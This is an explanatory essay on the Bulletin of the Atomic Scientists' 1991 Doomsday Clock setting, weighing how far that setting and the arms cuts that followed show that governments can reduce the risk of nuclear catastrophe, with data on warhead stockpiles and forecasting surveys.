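# The 1991 Doomsday Clock setting as evidence that catastrophic risk can be reduced

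## How the Clock came to stand at 17 minutes to midnight

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock face with its minute hand close to midnight. It belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit publication that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Midnight stands for a human-made global catastrophe. In 1947 that meant nuclear war; the Bulletin now also counts climate change, engineered disease and artificial intelligence. The people who set the Clock place the hand closer to midnight when they judge the danger to be greater. In late November 1991, for the December issue, they moved it back from 10 minutes to midnight to 17, the farthest from midnight it has ever stood.

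People now cite that move as evidence that governments can lower the risk of catastrophe. In *Tick, tick goes the Doomsday Clock*, the Chicago Tribune's editorial board tied it to that year's arms treaty and argued that diplomacy had worked for decades. The Bulletin's current calls for the United States, China and Russia to talk about nuclear weapons and AI also draw on the episode. How well it supports these arguments depends a good deal on what the people who moved the hand meant by it, which they explained in a short text.

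### A magazine cover

The Clock began as a cover design for the Bulletin in 1947, when its editors were turning a mimeographed newsletter into a magazine and had no money for a designer. Hyman Goldsmith, a co-editor, asked the painter Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. According to *The Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2017), Langsdorf first thought of using the symbol for uranium. After listening to the scientists argue about the bomb, she drew a clock to suggest that little time remained to get the weapons under control.

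Langsdorf drew the clock at seven minutes to midnight because of how it looked, not to measure anything. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin's timeline, quotes her as saying that "it seemed the right time on the page" and that "it suited my eye."

Nobody seems to have planned on moving the hand. Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's executive director from 2005 to 2015, described the early days in an oral history for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Kennette Benedict's Interview* (2016). The scientists wanted international control of nuclear energy and thought the world unsafe without it, so a fixed hand suited them. Then the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the hand went from seven minutes to three. Benedict said in the interview that the name of whoever decided this had been lost. A few months later, in *The Doomsday Clockwork*, she credited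 the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch. He is the most likely candidate, but the record is evidently unclear.

The first setting was an arbitrary layout choice, and every later one adjusted the Clock from there to reflect a judgement about world events. Seventeen minutes is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the other settings.

### Who moves the hand

Rabinowitch, a Russian-born scientist with contacts in and out of government in many countries, set the Clock until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's usual account of what happened next is oversimplified. Benedict writes that the Science and Security Board, a panel of nuclear, climate and technology experts, took over in 1973. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said the same in an interview with The Walrus, *The Doomsday Clock*. The board does set the Clock each year now, after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes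 several Nobel laureates.

According to the 1991 editorial, the Bulletin's Board of Directors moved the hand. The board also made the next move, in 1995, and was still setting the Clock in 2007, with advice from the sponsors, according to the Bulletin's statement *5 minutes to midnight*. An expert panel may have had a part in the 17-minute setting, but the magazine's directors were responsible for it. They had no annual schedule and moved the hand when they thought events called for it. Their chairman, Leonard Rieser, had worked on the Manhattan Project, according to The University of Chicago Magazine.

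Before 1991 the Clock had ranged from 2 to 12 minutes to midnight. It reached 2 in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had each tested a hydrogen bomb, and 12 in 1963, after they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The table starts when the Clock was at its closest to midnight in the 1980s. The reasons listed are shortened from the Bulletin's.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
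|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 3 minutes | A faster arms race; the superpowers had almost stopped talking |
| 1988 | 6 minutes | US–Soviet treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
| 1990 | 10 minutes | Fall of the Berlin Wall and of Soviet-backed governments in Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Arms treaty, failed Soviet coup, nuclear cuts by Bush and Gorbachev |
| 1995 | 14 minutes | Missed chances to disarm; cooler US–Russian relations |
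| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course despite clear signs of danger |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | More aggressive and nationalistic major powers; collapsing cooperation |

When the editors moved the Clock from four minutes to midnight to three in 1984, they wrote of hope giving way to foreboding (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1984). In less than eight years, their successors moved it back by 14 minutes, seven of them in a single move in 1991.

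At the start of 1991, it was not obvious that the Clock would move to 17 minutes to midnight. *Disaster Symbol*, a Los Angeles Times article from that February, reported that the Clock's keepers were watching the Gulf War closely. They left the Clock at 10 minutes to midnight.

### The reasons, in order

Rieser moved the hand back to 17 minutes to midnight at the Bulletin's offices near the University of Chicago on 26 November 1991, according to a photo caption in the Chicago Tribune editorial. Popular histories often get the sequence wrong. *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75* (Newcott, 2022) lists the end of the Soviet Union among the events that produced the setting, but the Soviet Union dissolved a month after Rieser moved the hand. The directors were judging relations between two governments that still existed, though the Soviet government was visibly in trouble.

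The directors explained the setting in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (1991), the lead story of the December issue. It opens with the conclusion that the Clock was "in a new region because we feel the world has entered a new era." It then gives the reasons, starting with changes in East–West relations in roughly chronological order.

The directors first cited a treaty, but they misnamed it. They wrote, "The Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty was revived and promptly signed." Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had in fact signed the Strategic Arms *Reduction* Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991. It required both sides to reduce their strategic weapons, the long-range nuclear weapons able to strike the other superpower's homeland. The Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT) dated from the 1970s and capped the number of missile launchers while leaving thousands of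 warheads in place. The error doesn't affect the directors' argument, since they plainly meant the new treaty, but any quotation of the passage needs a correction.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Gorbachev and failed within days. The directors thought that this failure had, among other results, "significantly reduced what might have been years of negotiations" between the two countries. They did not explain how, but presumably the officials most hostile to arms cuts had just lost their power to block them. Unlike the other reasons for moving the hand, this one concerned negotiations that had not yet happened, so nobody could check it in November 1991.

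The third reason was Bush's speech of 27 September, which announced the withdrawal of thousands of tactical weapons. These are shorter-range nuclear weapons meant for use in battle or at sea, such as artillery shells and depth charges. The directors added that many strategic missiles and the fleet of B-52 bombers had come off "hair-trigger alert".

Hair-trigger alert is a state of readiness in which crews can launch nuclear weapons within minutes of an order. Governments adopt it because they fear a surprise attack. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, so a government that relies on them wants to be able to fire before the other side's warheads land. A warhead takes about half an hour to travel from one superpower to the other. Detecting the launch and passing on the news takes up part of that time, and a president may have only a few minutes left to decide whether the warning is real.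 In 1995, according to the Bulletin's timeline, the Russian military mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to strike the United States. Taking weapons off alert, even without reducing their number, adds steps between the order and the launch, which gives people time to find a mistake.

Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar measures and, in the directors' phrase, "upped the ante" by indicating that the Soviet Union would suspend nuclear testing.

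The directors concluded from these events that the Cold War and its arms race were over. They wrote that events had stripped away the "illusion" that tens of thousands of nuclear weapons could guarantee national security.

When Rieser moved the hand, the treaty was not quite four months old and the two presidents' announcements were about two months old. Bombers had already stood down and missiles had come off alert, but most of the other changes the directors were rewarding were still signatures, orders and promises. The directors knew this. *The Durango Herald* reported in a 2017 feature that the Bulletin had noted in its December issue that the world still held some 50,000 nuclear weapons.

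### Off the scale, and not easily agreed

The move also put the hand two minutes outside the range of the Clock's design. Langsdorf had started with a whole clock face but, as Newcott relates, cut it down to the last quarter, so it showed only the final 15 minutes before midnight. According to the editorial, John A. Simpson, a physicist and one of the Bulletin's founders, recalled that a 15-minute scale was all anyone thought they would need in their lifetimes. In her National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Benedict called the 1991 setting "off the chart, really, out of the last quadrant." No other setting has gone past the 15-minute mark.

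The seven-minute move was also the largest up to then, as the directors noted. Earlier large moves, such as the one from 7 to 12 minutes to midnight in 1963, had been five minutes.

"The present move was not easily agreed upon," they wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists editorial. Some directors and some sponsors had started with "divergent views", and the consensus came only "on balance". The editorial covers this in a couple of sentences and does not specify what the disagreement was about. According to The Durango Herald, it was about how significant the new treaty was. That is plausible, but the newspaper was writing 25 years later. It would be useful to know whether the doubters wanted 12 minutes, 15 minutes or no change.

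In the editorial, the directors praised the United States for its September cuts and, a few lines later, asked it to go further on testing. After describing Gorbachev's offer to suspend tests, they wrote that they hoped for "a positive response" from the United States.

Other contributors to the issue were less guarded. One essayist called Bush's disarmament speech the beginning of the end of nuclear weapons, and an illustrator drew missile fins sticking out of a trash can. The magazine's editor, Mike Moore, conceded that this was "pretty optimistic", but he thought people could be forgiven for occasionally believing that a world without nuclear weapons had become possible, "however remote" the chance.

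The accounts most readers now see include almost none of this hesitation. In *The Doomsday Clockwork*, Benedict attributes the 1991 setting to START and the end of the Cold War, and leaves out the coup, the September and October announcements and the board's disagreement. The entry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists timeline includes the announcements but omits the divided board, the remaining stockpile and the request about testing.

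The timeline entry also describes a larger achievement than the directors did in 1991. They wrote that "many" strategic missiles had come off alert, in a sentence about Bush's measures, while the timeline entry refers to "most of the missiles and bombers in both countries". A later timeline entry, on the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998, reports that more than 7,000 American and Russian weapons could be launched within 15 minutes, which fits "many" better than "most". The editorial is the better source for what the directors believed in 1991.

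Hanes (2012), in the popular account *7 Moments in the History of the Doomsday Clock*, writes that the Bulletin took the exceptional step of holding a public symposium in 1991 before it settled on a time. The evidence for this is thin. Hanes places the symposium after the breakup of the Soviet Union, which cannot be right because the decision was made in November. The directors next moved the hand in 1995, after a day of open testimony from 12 invited witnesses, and *Nuclear danger reassessed* (The University of Chicago Magazine, 1996) called that the "first-ever public setting" of the Clock. The Bulletin could still have held a public discussion in 1991 without setting the Clock in public, but it seems at least as likely that someone misremembered the 1995 event as happening in 1991.

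At the 1995 session Rieser, who was still chairman, recalled that in 1991 many people had expected fewer weapons, an end to their spread, tighter control of nuclear material and a ban on all nuclear tests. There had been some progress, including the removal of weapons from several former Soviet republics. But Russia lacked the money to make the cuts it had agreed to, and Russia and the United States still had more than 35,000 nuclear weapons between them. "Opportunities have been missed, open doors closed," Rieser said, and he moved the clock's hand forward to 14 minutes to midnight.

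## What a Clock setting can show about risk

The directors who set the Clock to 17 minutes to midnight judged that the world had become safer. They had no formula for turning that judgement into a time, and neither do their successors. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors from 2006 to 2018, according to Inference, described the method in *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a January 2018 interview in The New Republic. He said a group of people explore each question, discuss it at great length and converge on a number, and "that number is frankly arbitrary."

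The time is not a probability either. A probability of nuclear war must refer to a particular event within a particular period, and nobody has specified either for 17 minutes. In a Q&A that TRANSCEND reposted, the Bulletin wrote that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that its keepers study past events and existing trends. WBHM's *The Doomsday Clock has never been closer to metaphorical midnight* quotes a passage in which the Bulletin compares itself to a doctor making a diagnosis. The comparison seems fair up to a point, but a doctor, unlike the Bulletin, has seen how other patients with the same symptoms fared.

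The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has sometimes gone further and made claims about the likelihood of catastrophe. Its timeline quotes the Science and Security Board's warning, repeated in 2015 and 2016, that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high". In 2020 the board called the world more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War. Nobody can check these claims because they don't include a number or a date.

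### Twelve times as far from midnight

The Clock was set at 17 minutes (1,020 seconds) to midnight in 1991 and now stands at 85 seconds, so the hand was twelve times as far from midnight then as it is now. There is no basis for inferring that today's risk is twelve times as high.

Nobody has defined how much danger a minute on the Clock represents, and the amount has evidently changed. The 1991 directors moved the hand by seven minutes. In 2025 the board moved it by one second and wrote that even this was "an indication of extreme danger". Krauss gave part of the explanation in the New Republic interview when he said that people want some distance left between now and doomsday, so the moves get smaller as the hand gets closer. Because the amount of danger per minute changes, ratios between Clock settings are meaningless.

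Krauss thought the direction of a move mattered more than the position of the hand. But he also said the 2018 setting was significant because it equalled the closest ever, which compares positions set 65 years apart. The record set in 1991 relies on the same kind of comparison. Calling that year the safest since 1947 assumes that its directors used the same scale as Eugene Rabinowitch, who was setting the Clock in 1963. The safer claim is that the directors thought the danger lower in November 1991 than when the hand had last moved, in 1990.

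The Clock also covers more risks than it did in 1991. That setting was mainly about nuclear war, but the Bulletin has counted climate change since 2007 and bioterrorism and AI since 2015, according to The New York Review of Books. The board could now move the hand forward even if it saw no change in the nuclear danger. Some of the gap between 1,020 seconds and 85 must come from these additions, but the board publishes a single time for all the risks, so readers can't tell how much.

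Even for nuclear war alone, a setting combines how likely a war is with how bad it would be. *Five to* (2007), a post on the history blog Airminded, points out that the Clock stood at two or three minutes to midnight in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had very few strategic warheads. A serious two-way nuclear war became possible only in the 1960s, yet the Clock makes that decade look like the sanest period before the 1990s.

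### What the directors added to the news

Newspapers had already reported the main events the directors cited in 1991, including the arms treaty, the failed coup and the two presidents' announcements. Someone who cites the treaty and the Clock as separate evidence that risk fell is therefore counting the treaty twice. The setting adds only the directors' opinion of what these events meant taken together.

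That opinion has some value because the directors had followed the arms race for years, but how much is hard to measure, since there has been no nuclear war to compare their settings with. The Bulletin exists to warn people and had little to gain from telling them that things were better, which makes the 1991 move more credible than another step towards midnight would have been. But its founders had also wanted international control of nuclear weapons from the beginning, and a signed treaty was the kind of event most likely to persuade its directors to move the Clock back. Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist, made a similar objection in 2010, when he wrote that the Clock overestimated the effects of formal arms control and of developments in nuclear testing.

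The setting is decent evidence that well-informed people thought the danger had fallen. It is weak evidence of how far.

### October 1962 and January 1995

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the crisis. On 24 October, on a plane to Washington, the chemist Harrison Brown started writing a guest editorial for the Bulletin, unsure whether anyone would ever publish it. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, according to a Guardian passage quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. The Clock did not move when the Bulletin published its first editorials on the crisis, which ran from December 1962 to February 1963 according to *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette* (Wargowski, 2022).

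The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in 1963 it was moved back in response to the atmospheric test ban. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock in Fiction and Reality* treats the crisis as an example of a general rule that single events do not move the Clock, and notes that the Bulletin also did not change it immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rabinowitch defended this principle, writing that the Clock was meant to reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger", not the ups and downs of international politics. The science writer Tom Chivers, who otherwise criticizes the Clock in UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020), accepts that the crisis ended too quickly for the Bulletin to respond.

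It is coherent to measure only the risk in ordinary years, but doing so may leave out much of the total. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three, and even". He may have exaggerated, but if the chance of such a war is 1% in an ordinary year, the cumulative risk would take about 40 ordinary years to reach the lower of his two figures.

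The Clock's keepers also could not have known how bad things were. Chivers recounts the case of B-59, a Soviet submarine near Cuba that carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships were dropping warning charges to make it surface, and its crew had been out of radio contact for days. The captain wanted to fire the torpedo and had the political officer's consent, which would have been enough on the other submarines in the group. The group's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked them out of it. The public learned of this only many years later.

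The Clock still stood at 17 minutes to midnight when the Norwegian rocket set off a false alarm in Russia in January 1995. The better relations that the directors had considered may well have made President Yeltsin readier to doubt the warning, but they didn't make a false warning less likely or give him more time. The directors had welcomed the removal of many weapons from alert, but the danger that January came from the weapons still on alert.

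The Bulletin's timeline mentions the rocket first in explaining why the hand moved forward later that year, but it focuses mostly on how the scare helped American hard-liners argue that Russia could be as much of a threat as the Soviet Union had been.

### Critics and defenders

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has called the Clock a stunt and pointed out that it was farther from midnight in 1962 than in 2007, a much calmer year. After leaving the Bulletin's board, Krauss conceded that the Clock was unscientific and called it "a publicity stunt—and a successful one" (quoted in Brane Space, 2020). He said that publicity had been the point, since people would rather not think about nuclear weapons.

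In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker makes a broader argument that applies to the Clock, though he doesn't mention it. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the catastrophes, so any probability given for a very rare one reflects someone's confidence. Pinker thinks these estimates run too high, because frightening scenarios are easy to imagine and because people take prophets of doom more seriously than calm observers. If he is right, the 1991 setting is stronger evidence of reduced risk, because the group that chose it resisted the temptation to sound grave.

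Pinker also worries that constant alarm makes people give up. Eric Chivian, a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, replied in the Bulletin that people who do not recognise a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it, though he was writing about nuclear war and the environment in general (Chivian, 2018). Both could be right about different readers. Neither point has much to do with whether the Clock is set accurately.

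Chivers objects that the Clock frightens people because it sounds like an objective measurement. He wrote that setting it closer to midnight in 2020 than at the time of the first hydrogen bomb tests was "not scientific risk assessment: this is PR." *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (The American Spectator, 2026) makes a more partisan complaint, that the yearly announcement increasingly feels like a political performance in support of a progressive narrative.

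Some of the doubts come from people who share the Bulletin's fears. Joseph Cirincione, a former director of non-proliferation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, believes that the world is seconds away from nuclear catastrophe. But in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), he asked what moving the Clock from 89 seconds to 75 would mean, and feared that the metric loses its power so close to midnight. He would keep it anyway, because no other symbol has had nearly as much traction and it has "a proven track record", though that record is of getting attention rather than of accuracy.

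Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, defended the Clock to 404 Media on much the same ground. She doubted that a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people as the Clock, and said, "It's not just a warning, it's a call to action." That is a good reason to keep the Clock, but it gives less support for using the 1991 setting as evidence, because a call to action can succeed without measuring anything.

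### Putting numbers on nuclear war

Other researchers have asked for probabilities directly. The largest survey of nuclear experts so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. They defined a catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. Participants typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires, one about how a catastrophe might happen and one about policies.

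The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% among a separate sample of 401 members of the public. Spread evenly over the period, the experts' median comes to roughly a quarter of a percent a year. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%.

These numbers are still opinions, as Pinker would say. Most of the evidence that good forecasters beat chance comes from questions about the next one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and most of their participants lived in the United States or Western Europe. But readers can see the question and how much people disagreed, which they can't with the Clock, because the Bulletin's directors published only one number in 1991 even though they also disagreed.

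There seems to be no comparable survey from 1991. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about nuclear war in 1988 and again in 1997. His results would be a useful check on the Clock, but the summary in Williams and colleagues gives only the 1997 figures. That year, 11 experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years at 29%. The Clock then stood at 14 minutes to midnight, the second-safest setting it has ever had. The difference between this 29% and the 5% from 2024 doesn't show that the danger has fallen, because the use of a single bomb would count in the first case but not in the second. The sample of 11 experts is also very small.

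Williams and colleagues also asked about six general policies. These included a treaty banning all nuclear tests, an end to the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and limits on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. Two others were clear favourites: a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis, and a "failsafe review", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off or be launched by mistake and plans how to prevent them. The table gives median answers.

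| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| All six policies together | 50% | 42% | Not given | Not given |

So informed people think that governments could lower the risk a good deal but doubt that they will. They also expected some measures to help more than others. Summits between hostile countries, for example, did not change the median forecast. A later article based on the survey, presented at a Harvard seminar (Belfer Center, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*), again ranks crisis communication first and finds that pledges not to use nuclear weapons first matter relatively little. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, examined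 how far skilled forecasters and experts agree on the probability of nuclear use and of escalation afterwards.

An arms treaty can lower a forecaster's estimate of risk because it may leave fewer weapons to use, or because it may be a sign that the two countries are getting on better. In their policy questionnaire, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the difference the policy itself would make, such as a reduction in weapons. In 1991 the Bulletin's directors set the Clock to 17 minutes to midnight in response to both the treaty and the thaw in relations that produced it, without separating the two.

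## What was cut after 1991, and what caused the cuts

START was not yet in force when Leonard Rieser moved the Clock to 17 minutes to midnight in November 1991. It took effect on 5 December 1994, and the United States and Russia finished the cuts it required on 5 December 2001, ten years after the Clock change. Bush and Gorbachev had also promised, without a treaty, to withdraw tactical weapons, and those withdrawals happened much sooner.

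### How START worked

START allowed each side 6,000 "accountable" warheads on 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Only 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles, according to the treaty summary *START I*. The Federation of American Scientists lists a further limit for the Soviet side of 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles, half the number of heavy missiles it then had. Each heavy missile carried ten warheads and could in principle destroy several missiles in their silos, which gave its owner a reason to fire first and the other side a reason to fire as soon as it had warning of an attack.

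Inspectors could not look inside every missile every day, so the negotiators assigned each type a fixed number of warheads. They undercounted the weapons on bombers because they worried less about bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and can be called back. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Most American bombers with such missiles counted as ten, although they could carry twenty.

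The discount makes it hard to say how large a cut the treaty required. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a reduction to 6,000 warheads from 10,000–12,000 on each side in 1991, which would be a cut of 40–50%. But *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)*, a summary on an educational website, puts the cut in long-range warheads at only 15% for the United States and 25% for the Soviet Union. The actual cuts were larger than those lower figures. Bleek, in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions*, reported that the two countries had reduced their strategic arsenals by more than 40% since September 1990 and had decommissioned more than 4,000 warheads. Given the size of their original arsenals, that must mean more than 4,000 each.

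Russia ended up with 1,136 delivery vehicles and 5,518 warheads, according to a Foreign Ministry statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced. Because the number of vehicles was far below the treaty's limit of 1,600, a shortage of money probably constrained Russia's forces more than the treaty did.

START's verification was unusually thorough. The two sides exchanged data on their forces, inspected each other's bases and shared telemetry, the signals that a missile sends back during a test flight. NTI notes that data exchanges and inspections of missiles' technical characteristics began soon after the signing. So in late 1991 each side was already getting information about the other under the treaty, though neither had yet been required to give up a weapon.

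The collapse of the Soviet Union caused most of the delay. It left strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and all four joined START through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to give up their nuclear weapons, and by 1996 they had sent every warhead to Russia. This may be the most valuable outcome START helped bring about, but nobody had designed the treaty for it, and the Bulletin's directors could not have taken it into account when they set the Clock in November 1991.

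START also did not cover tactical weapons or require the parties to destroy warheads they took off missiles. Bleek reported estimates that in 2001 the United States held more than 5,000 strategic and tactical warheads in reserve and Russia more than 13,000.

### The cuts without a treaty

Bush's speech of 27 September 1991 covered many of the weapons that START left out. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, the United States withdrew and destroyed about 2,100 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, most of them deployed in Europe. It also removed all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. It then destroyed all its nuclear depth bombs, which made up about half of the naval tactical stockpile, and half of its other naval tactical weapons.

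*When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) reports that Bush also took all strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and stopped work on mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines. He said 503 land-based strategic missiles would come off alert and Soviet heavy bombers would keep their weapons in storage.

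A third NTI page estimates that the two governments withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. The figure is uncertain because the promises were political and did not provide for data exchange or inspections. The American cuts are well documented. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) reports that the number of non-strategic weapons has fallen by more than 90% since 30 September 1991. The Soviet cuts can only be estimated, and Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* warns of "a great deal of uncertainty" about how many such weapons existed before them.

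Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* describes this as a trade-off between speed and durability. Bush announced his cuts five weeks after the Moscow coup failed, while START took more than three years just to get from signature to entry into force. But Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. The United States was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards.

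### Did most of the missiles come off alert?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists timeline says that "most" missiles and bombers came off hair-trigger alert in 1991, while the directors wrote only that "many" missiles did. Data that the two governments exchanged for START show that in September 1990 the United States had 1,000 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union had 1,398. Bush and Gorbachev together took 953 of these off alert, or about 40%, so "many" is more accurate than "most" for land-based missiles.

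The American missiles were also the least powerful part of the force. Each Minuteman II carried one warhead, while other types carried three or ten, so the 450 missiles held less than a fifth of the warheads on American land-based missiles. The United States already planned to scrap them under START.

All the bombers stood down, and American crews did so for the first time since 1957. Of the two countries' 736 heavy bombers and their land-based missiles, 54% came off alert. The share drops to 36% if the 1,612 missiles on submarines are included. Both figures treat every bomber as having been on alert before, although only part of the American fleet ever was at one time and Soviet bombers normally were not.

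So "many" was right, but "most" is wrong for missiles. The number of weapons on alert eventually fell a long way, mainly as the forces shrank. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) counted about 1,800, down from 7,000 or more in 1998. The current figure is about 2,100, which also includes British and French warheads. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, describes these as warheads on ballistic missiles, so the bombers seem to have stayed off alert.

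### The warhead totals

The United States has published its own numbers, but those for the Soviet Union and Russia are outside estimates, mostly from a small group of researchers associated with the Federation of American Scientists.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 23,317 | Over 40,700 | About 70,300 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | Roughly 28,000–30,000 | About 50,000 |
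| 2001 | 10,526 | About 20,000 | About 31,500 |
| 2026 | About 3,700 | About 4,400 | About 12,200 |

The American figures for 1986 and 1991 are from NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), and the 2001 figure is from the Department of Energy's later edition. The Soviet peak is from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Russian and world totals for 2001 are from Norris and Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The 1986 world total and the 2026 figures are from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025). The 1991 world total is the round number the Bulletin gave that December, and the Soviet figure is that total minus every other country's weapons.

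The rows don't add up exactly because of retired warheads, which are intact but waiting to be dismantled. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) explains that the national figures in the current series exclude these warheads, while the world total includes them. Including retired warheads, the United States now has 5,042 and Russia has 5,420. The Russian figure for 2001 probably also includes thousands of retired warheads.

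The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by about 83% since 1986. Between a fifth and a third of that fall had already happened when the Clock was moved in 1991, depending on whether the Bulletin's figure of 50,000 warheads included retired ones. Kristensen and colleagues write that the overwhelming portion of the fall came in the 1990s. That looks overstated given these totals, but they are right that the pace has slowed, with the total dropping by fewer than 800 warheads a year since 2001.

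The American stockpile figures, which are the reliable ones, show two steep drops. The first, from 19,008 to 11,511, came in the two years after September 1991, before START had entered into force. Between September 1994 and September 2001, while the United States was carrying out the treaty's reductions, the stockpile fell by only 453 more. The second steep drop, from 10,027 in 2003 to 5,709 in 2007, came under George W. Bush, and the only new arms treaty of those years had no verification provisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* attributes the vast majority of the American reduction to the two Bush presidencies.

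Both of the big falls in the American stockpile therefore resulted largely from presidential decisions. START took warheads off missiles and bombers and let each side confirm that the other had done the same, which was very valuable, but the United States put many of those warheads in storage. The 1991 case is strong evidence that governments can cut their arsenals, but weaker evidence that arms treaties cause the cuts.

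### Fewer weapons and the risk of war

The cuts have probably lowered the death toll of an all-out nuclear war, but it would still be far above a tolerable level. Kristensen and Norris judged in 2013 that China, Pakistan, India and Israel, with at most about 250 warheads each, could all cause catastrophic humanitarian and climatic damage well beyond their own regions. The United States and Russia each have more than ten times that number.

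The effect on the chance of war is harder to estimate. A president who believes missiles are on the way faces the same decision with 1,700 deployed warheads as with 10,000. Cuts could raise the danger if they left one side with so few weapons that the other hoped to destroy them all in a single attack, though neither superpower was close to having so few in 1991.

Alert levels affect the chance of war more directly, since a missile that needs hours of preparation can't be launched in a ten-minute panic. But taking 40% of the missiles off alert doesn't remove 40% of this risk, because a single mistaken order would apply to all the missiles that remained ready, as it would have in the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995.

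The withdrawal of tactical weapons is the cut most likely to have reduced the risk of war. These weapons were scattered among ships, submarines and army units, often far from any political leader, and a crew could lose one or a frightened officer could use one. The nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962 was one of them. Moving such weapons off ships and into storage prevents a war from starting this way for as long as they stay there.

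### Why it happened when it did

*Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the nine years of "fitful negotiations" that preceded START. Talks alone were clearly not enough, since the two sides made no progress in the first few years and had almost stopped speaking by 1984. But by 1991 they had agreed on definitions, counting rules and inspection procedures. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* calls the treaty "indispensable" as a framework for deep reductions. That may slightly overstate its importance, given the American stockpile figures, but it is hard to imagine Bush making such large cuts so quickly if he had known Soviet forces only from satellite photographs.

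The big change in the mid-1980s was in Moscow, where Gorbachev took power in 1985. The Soviet arsenal peaked the following year. Gorbachev dropped his predecessors' policies and refused to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe.

Economic weakness also favored cuts. Sokov, who worked on START as a Soviet diplomat, and Potter think that the savings from disarmament mattered even more to Moscow than to Washington. Yet the Soviet economy had been struggling for years while the arsenal grew, and North Korea, which is far poorer, is adding warheads today. Poverty made cuts more attractive to a leader who already wanted them, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to cause them by itself.

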